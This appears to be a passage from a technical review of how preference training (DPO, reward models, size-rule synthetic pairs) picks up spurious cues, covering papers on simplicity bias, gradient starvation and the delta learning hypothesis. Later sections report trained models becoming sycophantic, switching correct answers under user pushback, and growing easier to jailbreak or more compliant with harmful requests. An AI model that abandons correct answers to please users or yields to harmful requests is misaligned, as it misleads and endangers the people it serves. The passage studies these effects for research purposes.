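| The worse response has the cue | −2.10 | 11% |

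When the cue and quality conflict, the model's predictions always follow the cue. This fits the training data, where the two conflict in 32% of the pairs and the label follows the cue in 89% of those. On held-out pairs of the same kind, the model would predict 95% of the labels correctly, and its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated.

The model's weight on quality is also exactly what it would have been without the cue. It would therefore rank responses correctly on a test set without the cue, but do no better than chance on one where the better and the worse response have the cue equally often.

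The cue slows the learning of quality. At the start of training, the average pull towards quality is 0.20 per pair, half the chosen response's average quality advantage of 0.4. If the cue reached its final weight before quality had gained any weight, the pull would be only 0.038. With enough training, the weight on quality would still reach 0.85, but developers often stop after a single pass over the data.

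### When the cue never fails

The cue's weight $b$ stays at 2.94 because the cue favours the rejected response in 5% of pairs. The model is confidently wrong on most of these, so each pulls the weight down strongly. If the cue favours the chosen response in every pair, no pair pulls the weight down. Increasing $b$ then always lowers the loss a little further, so its optimal value, $\ln(1/0)$, is infinite.

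Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what gradient descent does in this situation. Their theorem covers logistic regression on data that some weighted sum of the features can classify without error. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat{w}\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges.

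In the example with a perfect cue, every pair has $s=1$ and either $q=1$ or $q=-1$. The margins are $b+a$ and $b-a$, and the shortest weight vector that makes both at least 1 has $a=0$ and $b=1$. The weight on the cue, $b$, therefore grows without limit, while the weight on quality, $a$, settles where $0.7e^{-a}=0.3e^{a}$. This value is 0.42, half of what it was with the imperfect cue. On a pair without the cue, the model would now give the better response a 60% probability instead of 70%.

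The growth is slow, because each further increase of 1 in the cue's weight multiplies the total number of steps needed by about 2.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes late training on such data as mostly lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them. Real training runs end long before the limit, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) would eventually stop the growth. Soudry and colleagues also note that the direction is specific to plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam. Even with these differences, no pair ever pushes the cue's weight back down. Perfect cues are unlikely in human-labelled data, but a generation rule can easily create one, for instance if every chosen response comes from a prompt that asks for the same opening sentence.

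### Networks that stop at the simplest feature

So far the features have been given in advance, but a neural network has to construct them, and some are harder to construct than others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to see what happens when a simple and a complex feature both predict the label. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. The simplest feature needs only one, while the complex features need more because the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

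The networks used only the simplest feature. Scrambling all the complex features at once left their predictions unchanged, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one, although the same networks learnt the complex features well when the simple one was missing. In an image version of the test, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit.

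One of their experiments resembles the two-feature example. The simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of the test examples right, when a complex feature could have given them 100%. Relying on the cue was statistically justified in the two-feature example, because the labels agreed with it, but it was not justified here. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a general definition of the bias and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

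Training may pick up whatever separates the pairs because an example's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. Learning the frequent feature raises the margins, which leaves too little gradient for the rarer one to be learnt at a normal speed. In preference data, a polite tone might appear in all the chosen responses, while any particular kind of harm appears in only a few of the rejected ones.

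Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, found that a tiny change in the data can trigger the effect. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane, and it learnt a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes. The network then ignored the vertical coordinate, even with longer training, weight decay, dropout or a different optimiser.

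Pezeshki and colleagues also proved a version of the result for two features of unequal strength, in a linearised network trained with weight decay. If the features are coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Starvation can therefore affect what the network finally learns as well as how fast it learns. They add that starvation sometimes helps, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable after training.

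A related result comes from contrastive learning on images, in which an encoder learns to recognise two altered versions of one picture among many other pictures. Despite the name, this has little in common with contrastive prompting. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that, in an idealised setting, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while discarding any given feature, so a low loss is not evidence that the encoder has captured what its developers care about. They also trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture.

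Robinson and colleagues also made the task harder by concentrating on pictures that the encoder found difficult to tell apart. The encoder got better at capturing shape and texture but worse at capturing colour. In a second proof, they showed that this happens because the best encoder discards any feature shared by all the pictures in a comparison. Preference pairs work a little differently, because a feature on which both responses match produces no gradient, so its weight stays the same. Matching the responses in length, for example, would stop a reward model from learning to favour length but would not remove an existing preference for it.

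Shah et al., Pezeshki et al. and Robinson et al. trained networks from scratch, mostly on small artificial problems. A reward model, by contrast, starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, which may represent "this helps with a crime" about as directly as "this is polite". Experiments are needed to determine which of the two is simpler for a given model, and the answer may change as models improve.

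### The theory for preference pairs

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) combined these ideas in an analysis of DPO, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. (Moya also led the work on *Selective Tie Learning*.) They divide the features into those that determine a response's true value and spurious ones (shortcut cues), and they assume that changing a cue alone would not change people's preferences. They analyse a policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each prompt. DPO then becomes logistic regression on $\Delta\phi$. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model with zero weights, the same equations describe a separate linear reward model.

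At the start every margin is zero and every pair has a pull of one half. Averaged over the data, the first step moves the weights in the direction of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$$

If chosen responses are more polite on average than rejected ones, training increases the weight on politeness from the first step. This early drift is proportional to the average difference in politeness.

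Later pairs could in principle undo the drift, so Moya and colleagues also worked out where the weights come to rest. The sigmoid makes an exact solution impossible in general. They replaced it by a straight line, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}$, which gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

Here $\tilde\theta^\star$ is the final change in the weights from the reference model. With a single quality feature $q$ and a single cue $s$, the solution for the cue is

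$$\tilde\theta_s^\star=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{qs}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{qs}^2}$$

A cue can gain weight through either of the two terms in the numerator. The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean bias, which is present if the cue favours chosen responses on average. The term with $\Sigma_{qs}$, the average product of the two differences, is what Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage. It can give a cue weight even if the cue favours chosen and rejected responses equally. Suppose chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, but the chosen response tends to be longer in pairs with a large quality gap. The formula then gives length a negative weight, because the straight-line version of the loss is lowest when all pairs have similar margins, and penalising length lowers the margins that quality has made too large.

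They prove that the final weight on the cues is nonzero for almost all values of the averages if either channel is open. But if the labels depend on quality alone, through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model can read quality fully, then the cue has no weight at the exact optimum of the logistic loss. This holds however closely cue and quality correlate, because the cue adds no information about the label beyond what quality provides. A cue therefore keeps its weight only if it helps predict the label beyond what the model can read of quality, or if training stops early.

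Contrastive prompting meets that condition by design, because the prompt that sets the label also affects the tone. When two responses are equally harmless, the polite one is still more likely to be marked chosen.

The straight-line approximation is accurate only for small margins. Moya and colleagues put its error below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. DPO starts within this range but may leave it during training. In the two-feature example, where the largest margin is 3.79, the approximate formula (with $\beta=1$) correctly gives the cue more weight than quality, but both weights are much too small. It gives 0.17 for quality and 1.74 for the cue, while the exact values are 0.85 and 2.94.

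Their own simulations show the same limit. With normally distributed feature differences and no simulated judge, margins stayed below 1 and the weights were close to the predicted values. When a simulated judge labelled the pairs by quality alone and the cues correlated with quality, margins grew past 1. The weight on the cues rose above the predicted value and then fell slowly, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. In a third setting, where margins were even larger, correcting for the flattening of the sigmoid restored the fit.

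### Why more of the same data does not help

Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after deployment into two parts. The first is estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of pairs and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number. The second comes from the difference between the training data and the situations in which people use the model. It depends on the weights that infinite training data would produce, so adding pairs doesn't change it. In the two-feature example, a million extra pairs would only give more precise estimates of the cue's 95% and the resulting weight of 2.94.

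Relying on a cue does no harm as long as the cue stays as reliable as it was in training. If a chatbot's harmless answers are always polite and its harmful answers are always rude, a reward model that scores only tone works. But optimising the chatbot against that reward model changes what the chatbot writes, and rewarding politeness is a direct way to produce polite harmful answers.

In a simulation with linear models, Moya and colleagues increased the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs. Accuracy rose slightly on pairs like those in training but levelled off just below 50% on pairs with the cue reversed. The result was similar for a small neural network whose inputs were quality and cues mixed together by a fixed random network. Its accuracy on reversed pairs stayed at about 25% with up to 128,000 training pairs. Adding tie pairs improved both results.

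### Choosing hotels

Their experiment with a language model used an invented task. Each prompt describes a traveller and two hotels and asks which hotel is better for the traveller. The right answer depends on price, distance, star rating and the amenities that this traveller needs. The descriptions also give the street number, the floor, the age of the building, the year of renovation, the tier of the hotel chain, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, none of which affect the right answer. In the training data, however, better hotels systematically have newer buildings, bigger lobbies and so on.

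Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with ordinary DPO for one pass over 5,000 pairs, then tested it on three sets of 2,000 pairs.

| Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant details favour the better hotel, as in training | 92.25% |
| Irrelevant details unrelated to quality | 74.00% |
| Irrelevant details favour the worse hotel | 64.20% |

The model had learnt a lot about what makes a hotel suitable, or it would have scored far below 50% on the last set. Still, reversing details that should not matter lowered its score by 28 points. The labels contained no noise, so a model that weighed price, distance, rating and amenities correctly could have ignored everything else. The irrelevant details were probably easier to use because each one correlated with the hotel's overall value, while the relevant ones had to be combined and matched to the traveller.

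The result for reversed details is stable, averaging 64.1% over five training runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 74% is less certain, because the separate accuracies for the two answers, 74.48% and 77.81%, cannot average to 74.00%. The published table also has no score for Llama before training. People tend to prefer renovated hotels, and the model may already have had some of that preference. Because the cues were facts in the prompt, the experiment supports the general mechanism more than any claim about the tone or length of responses.

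### Planted cues under three training methods

A comparison from the data company Scale AI had less clear-cut results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses without using the rejected ones. DPO uses the pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad. The researchers trained 162 models in total, starting from three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and using nine kinds of planted pattern.

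Some patterns were cues in the strict sense, such as a date that appeared in every chosen answer and no rejected one. Others narrowed the training data, for instance to arithmetic problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on ordinary test questions when the pattern was in 10% of the training data and when it was in 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
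|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a text: a keyword in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text: a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text: answer never near the start | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
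| Questions on a text: correct answer always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: correct answers use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On two other instruction tasks, nearly all the models failed at both levels. SFT and KTO scored under 1%, and DPO scored between 4% and 13%.

The planted words and dates, the closest match to the cues in synthetic preference pairs, had almost no effect on accuracy under any method. The large losses came from narrow data, especially when almost every chosen response was "no answer". SFT lost the most accuracy there, as expected, since it trains the model to copy the chosen responses. DPO never lost more than 3 points on any task. Larger models were not consistently more robust. On the "no answer" data, the 70-billion-parameter model was the most accurate of the three models under KTO and the least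 accurate under SFT.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be fairly robust, at least in arithmetic. Their results could also mean that DPO hardly changed the models. It ran for one pass in batches of 512, at a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT ran for three passes at nearly seven times that rate. DPO's scores on the text questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the data contained, as they would if the training had done little. Scores for the untrained models would help settle this, but the results table doesn't include them.

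The test also differs from the one in the hotel experiment, where the model had to choose between two options and the cue pointed to the wrong one. Shuieh and colleagues graded whether freely written answers were correct. A model that had learnt to put a needless year into every correct answer would therefore have lost no marks, even though it had fully learnt the date cue.

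## Pairs that set a stronger model against a weaker one

Shuieh and colleagues added their cues deliberately, but one popular method of making synthetic pairs builds a cue into every pair as a side effect. A developer has two models of different sizes, usually from the same family, answer the same prompts. The developer then labels the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without having a person or judge model compare them. This is cheap, and the labels are usually right because larger models in a family tend to give better answers. But the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, so any consistent difference between the two models' answers predicts it, including differences unrelated to quality.

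The odds calculation from the two-feature example shows what a perfect reward model would learn from such pairs. Write $p_L(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ for the probabilities that the larger and the smaller model give to response $y$ for a given prompt. If each model wrote one of two responses, the odds that the larger model wrote $y_1$ are

$$\frac{p_L(y_1)\,p_S(y_2)}{p_L(y_2)\,p_S(y_1)}$$

The best margin is again the logarithm of the odds, so the ideal score is

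$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_L(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

plus any term that depends on the prompt alone. This score measures how typical a response is of the larger model as opposed to the smaller one. A correct answer scores higher if the larger model is correct more often. But if the larger model is also six times as likely to end with an offer of further help, such an offer adds about 1.8 (the logarithm of 6) to the score, assuming it is unrelated to the rest of the response.

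### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this recipe in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where "delta" means the quality gap. They hypothesize that preference training on some natural pairs improves a model beyond the quality of the chosen response. In these pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so fine-tuning on it does not help and may hurt.

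Even if such pairs exist, it doesn't follow that every pair with a quality gap helps. In a study of 21 datasets, covered later under difficulty, two made the model worse.

A pilot experiment by Geng and colleagues suggested the idea. They removed all responses from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. A stricter test used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen responses and a 3B model's as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the average to 64.3, and training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These effects are small but in the predicted direction.

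The main experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its developers had collected responses from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues started from the 8B version of Tülu 3 as it was before preference training. They kept the same prompts but generated responses only with small models and used the size rule in place of GPT-4o's scores. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

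| Preference data for DPO | Chosen generator's own average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The best low-compute dataset thus matched the high-compute one, using about 6% of the computation to generate responses. Its 0.4-point lead means little because nearly all of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. Without that benchmark, both datasets average 66.1. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for about a third of the gain over the starting model, but the rest includes 11 points on competition mathematics and 7 on school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

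The size rule's labels matched a GPT-4o judge's on 80.5% of the pairs. If the judge was always right, label noise was about 20%, less than in the RLCD data. Training on the judge's labels gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the rule's apparent mistakes did not help. But four labels in five could still be predicted from which model wrote each response, so this comparison cannot show what happens without that cue.

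Geng and colleagues also read some of the pairs. In some, the larger model solved a problem that the smaller one got wrong. In others, it gave more detail or worked through steps where the smaller one gave only an answer. The chosen responses were shorter on average, at 709 tokens compared with 777 for the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

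### How two weak generators can improve a stronger model

A proof for a simple classifier shows why this can work. Geng and colleagues represent the student (the model in training) and both generators as directions in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, $\theta^\star$. With a simplified preference loss, training on average moves the student along

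$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the chosen and rejected generators. Both may be worse than the student. As long as the chosen generator is closer to the truth than the rejected one, their difference has a component that points towards the truth.

The difference also contains everything else that distinguishes the generators. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^\star$ and the student, the chosen generator and the rejected generator. Training initially improves the student if

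$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\omega>0$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the irrelevant part of $v$ points in the same direction as the student's existing errors. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so $\omega$ is usually small. For an 80% accurate student and generators with 70% and 60% accuracy, the proof guarantees an improvement for at least 90% of generator pairs once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

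The guarantee depends on the generators' errors being random. Real generators share training data and model-family habits, and often use similar formatting, so their differences may well align with a student's existing faults. The theorem also covers only a limited amount of training. Further steps along $v$ keep adding the irrelevant part, which can eventually cancel the benefit.

### Three headings over two

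Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the responses differed systematically only in a surface feature. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer prompts with a set number of headings, checked the number with a program, and then trained the same model on the results. The test prompts asked for bolded sections without giving a number.

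| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |

After DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. In one printed example, the number of headings rose from 5 to 89 and the answer became almost unreadable. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the result depends on the one-heading difference, not on DPO in general.

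The pairs show only that three headings beat two. A score that rises with every heading fits them perfectly, and so does a score that peaks at three. The two scores differ only on answers with four or more headings, and the pairs contain none. Both generators give such answers a probability of roughly zero, so the ratio in the ideal score above is undefined for them and the model has to extrapolate. The trained model behaved as if every additional heading raised the score.

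Fine-tuning on answers with two or three headings kept the model much closer to its examples, because fine-tuning gives it a target to copy. When the examples had nine headings, the model still used more than nine.

In this experiment, the researchers targeted headings and removed every competing difference. In ordinary pairs, correctness and dozens of other features also contribute to the gradient, so a model is unlikely to go to such an extreme. But the experiment shows that a small difference in the data can produce a large one in the trained model. If a larger generator uses slightly more headings than a smaller one, the pairs don't show how many would be too many.

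### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Ai2 adopted this recipe for Olmo 3, a family of open models released in late 2025. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, a much larger size gap than 3B against 1.5B. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists pairs from the same two models in the data for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model.

The Olmo team wanted the largest possible contrast because further fine-tuning the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on Qwen3 32B's answers made the model worse. Pairing those answers with very poor ones made them useful for training again. The team also chose this approach for a practical reason. The judged datasets behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 drew on many different models, but few open models at the time published their reasoning.

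The team also filtered only the chosen responses, reasoning that a faulty rejected response may provide useful contrast. It removed chosen responses that mentioned other model developers, for example, so such mentions can occur only in rejected responses. That cue is probably harmless, since Olmo should not claim to be Qwen, but it shows that one-sided filtering can easily create a perfect predictor of the label.

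Length was a more serious problem. The team found that chosen responses tended to be longer than rejected ones and that this made the trained models wordier, so they limited the length difference within each pair to 100 tokens. This limit weakens the length cue but leaves the other differences between the two generators, such as formatting and tone.

For the non-reasoning version, the team combined 125,000 size-rule pairs with 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models, plus 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The two main sources improved the model in complementary ways. The dataset, called Dolci, and Olmo's intermediate versions are public, so other researchers have been able to look for side effects.

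### Smaller gains than a mixed dataset

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reported a much less favourable comparison. They begin with a formula for how well a surface feature predicts the label. Suppose a feature, such as a numbered list, appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen generator's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected generator's answers. If the two models answer independently, guessing the label from this feature alone is correct with probability

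$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If one model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer by whether it contains a list is right 75% of the time. Averages can hide this cue when the models' use of lists depends on the type of prompt. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its letters, and the smaller model does the reverse. In a dataset with equal numbers of mathematics and letter prompts, both models use lists equally often overall, but a model that recognises the type of prompt can still guess correctly 90% of the time.

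Drawing responses from many models weakens stylistic cues such as list use, since a model that often uses lists will sometimes produce the rejected response. A cue disappears completely only if it is unrelated to quality across the pool of models. If better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset of OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge model had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of a single pair of generators. They tried five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, then a set of nine generators ranked by benchmark scores rather than by a judge. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores after DPO, in percentage points.

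| Model in training | Original mixed data | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |

Two more models also did worse than when trained on the original data after training only on pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3 4B and a rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B. One of them lost 3 points.

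Length alone does not explain the results. The chosen response was longer in over 80% of the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs but in fewer than half of the OLMo pairs, which also gave small gains. The median length difference in pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B was 524 characters, or roughly 130 tokens at about four characters per token, so Ai2's 100-token limit would exclude more than half of these pairs. Formatting was another cue, and in one case it was enough for a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

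Curci and colleagues call the problem "reward hacking", meaning that the model gets better at ranking the training pairs but not at the benchmarks. Accuracy on the training pairs was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the mixed data. They take this as a sign that the models were using generator cues, since the prompts were the same in both cases. But the responses differed, and a wide quality gap or fewer labelling errors would also make pairs easier to rank, so the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

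The nine-generator experiment tests the effect of variety more directly, because it adds variety without adding a judge. It recovered about a third of the missing gain for Qwen2 and Gemma, a sixth for Qwen1.5 and nothing for Mistral. Much of the improvement was in following instructions. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9 points on that skill but lost about 3 each on school mathematics and coding. Variety apparently helps, but most of the original data's advantage must come from something else, probably the judge or the quality of the responses.

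These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs slightly beat the original data for OLMo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models and did not test Geng's best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. They also discarded answers that hit the length limit, so their rejected responses had fewer of the endless repetitions that may have provided useful contrast in the earlier data. Tuning may also matter. Geng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the number of pairs and the random seed for their best model. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often caused severe losses at ordinary learning rates and had to search for lower ones. Single-pair data can evidently work, but it seems to need more careful tuning than mixed data does.

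### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Benchmark averages can miss unintended effects of training on a model's behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied one such effect in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then objected, using 11 messages such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer, a rate they call sycophantic agreement.

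For Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12.5% before preference training and 31.6% after it. Training on only the half of the data judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate to 21.1%, while training on only the size-rule half raised it to 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%). For Tülu 3, the original judged data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers regenerated that data as size-rule pairs with the same two Qwen3 models, training on it raised the rate to 27.0%.

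Of the two generators, Qwen3 32B gave way in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%. The trained Olmo model gave way far more often than either. As with the headings, it seems to have learnt the direction of the difference between their responses and gone beyond both.

Blank and colleagues then trained Olmo on responses from 15 pairs of generators. They predicted its sycophancy from $\ln(s_c/s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the rates of the chosen and rejected generators. This follows from the ideal score for single-pair data, which is also a log ratio between the two generators. The prediction explained 76% of the variation, though some pairs did not fit the pattern.

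| Chosen generator (its rate) | Rejected generator (its rate) | Olmo's rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
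| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |

The OLMo 2 rows are the most informative because they help separate size from sycophancy. In most families the larger model is more sycophantic, but in this one the smaller model is, and Olmo became more sycophantic when the smaller model was the chosen generator. The Llama rows fit this pattern less well, because the pair with almost equal sycophancy rates had the larger effect. The training that produced the 0.6% in the second row also lowered Olmo's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because Olmo often failed to give a readable answer.

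None of this came from examples of sycophancy in the data. Only 4% of Dolci's pairs contain more than one exchange. The researchers found just 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them showed a model giving up a correct answer. A judge model also rated every pair for agreement with the user, and chosen and rejected responses scored about the same. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data discourages agreeing with false claims.

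The influence was also spread across many pairs. Olmo's sycophancy rate reached 14.3% with 10,000 random size-rule pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Removing the 60,000 pairs a data-tracing method ranked as most responsible didn't reduce the sycophancy. Six other preference-training methods had at least as large an effect as DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the full dataset raised the rate to only 21.3%, which again points to the contrast between chosen and rejected responses as a cause.

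However, the effect depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, Olmo gave way 97.5% of the time even before preference training, which left almost no room for an increase. Tülu's rate on these objections fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after training on the size-rule pairs. The pairs may have changed how the models react to vague doubt more than they changed the models' general readiness to agree.

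Other tests support a narrow reading of this result. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured three published models on three sycophancy benchmarks before and after preference training. Olmo 3's scores started between 60% and 84% and rose by only 2 to 4 points. SmolLM3's scores stayed the same on one benchmark and fell on the other two, even though its preference data included pairs from the same Qwen3 models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that earlier stages of training account for most sycophancy. It compares finished models whose data differed in many ways, while Blank and colleagues changed only the generators. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the generators matter, though the broader benchmarks better indicate how much a user would notice.

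### Harmful requests

Geng and colleagues had already found that their best model refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before but became easier to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Benchmark averages did not show this side effect. The table shows average resistance on three tests, with higher scores being better.

| Preference data | Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Trained model |
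|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1 |

Jailbreak resistance dropped most in the one case where the chosen generator was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the size rule ranked the two models wrongly on safety. That cannot be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pairs, where the chosen model was the safer one, and with the judged Tülu data. The prompts that all four datasets share may be partly responsible, as the researchers also suspect.

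According to Ai2 (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found that preference training had made Olmo 3 more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions inside a fictional story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in Dolci in which the chosen response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The size rule would produce such a pair whenever the larger model complied and the smaller one refused. Ai2 gives no figures and does not say whether the pairs came from the size-rule half of Dolci or the judged half.

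The judged half could be the cause, because the older OLMo 2 had a similar problem without the size rule. Its 378,341 pairs came from a pool of 20 models, and GPT-4o judged them. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that training on these pairs made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests that came with a distracting addition. Removing the 30,000 pairs that their method ranked highest eliminated 63% of the effect. The same method failed on sycophancy in Dolci. So some side effects come largely from identifiable pairs that a developer can remove or relabel, while others seem to come from small differences across the whole dataset.

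### Benchmark gains against side effects

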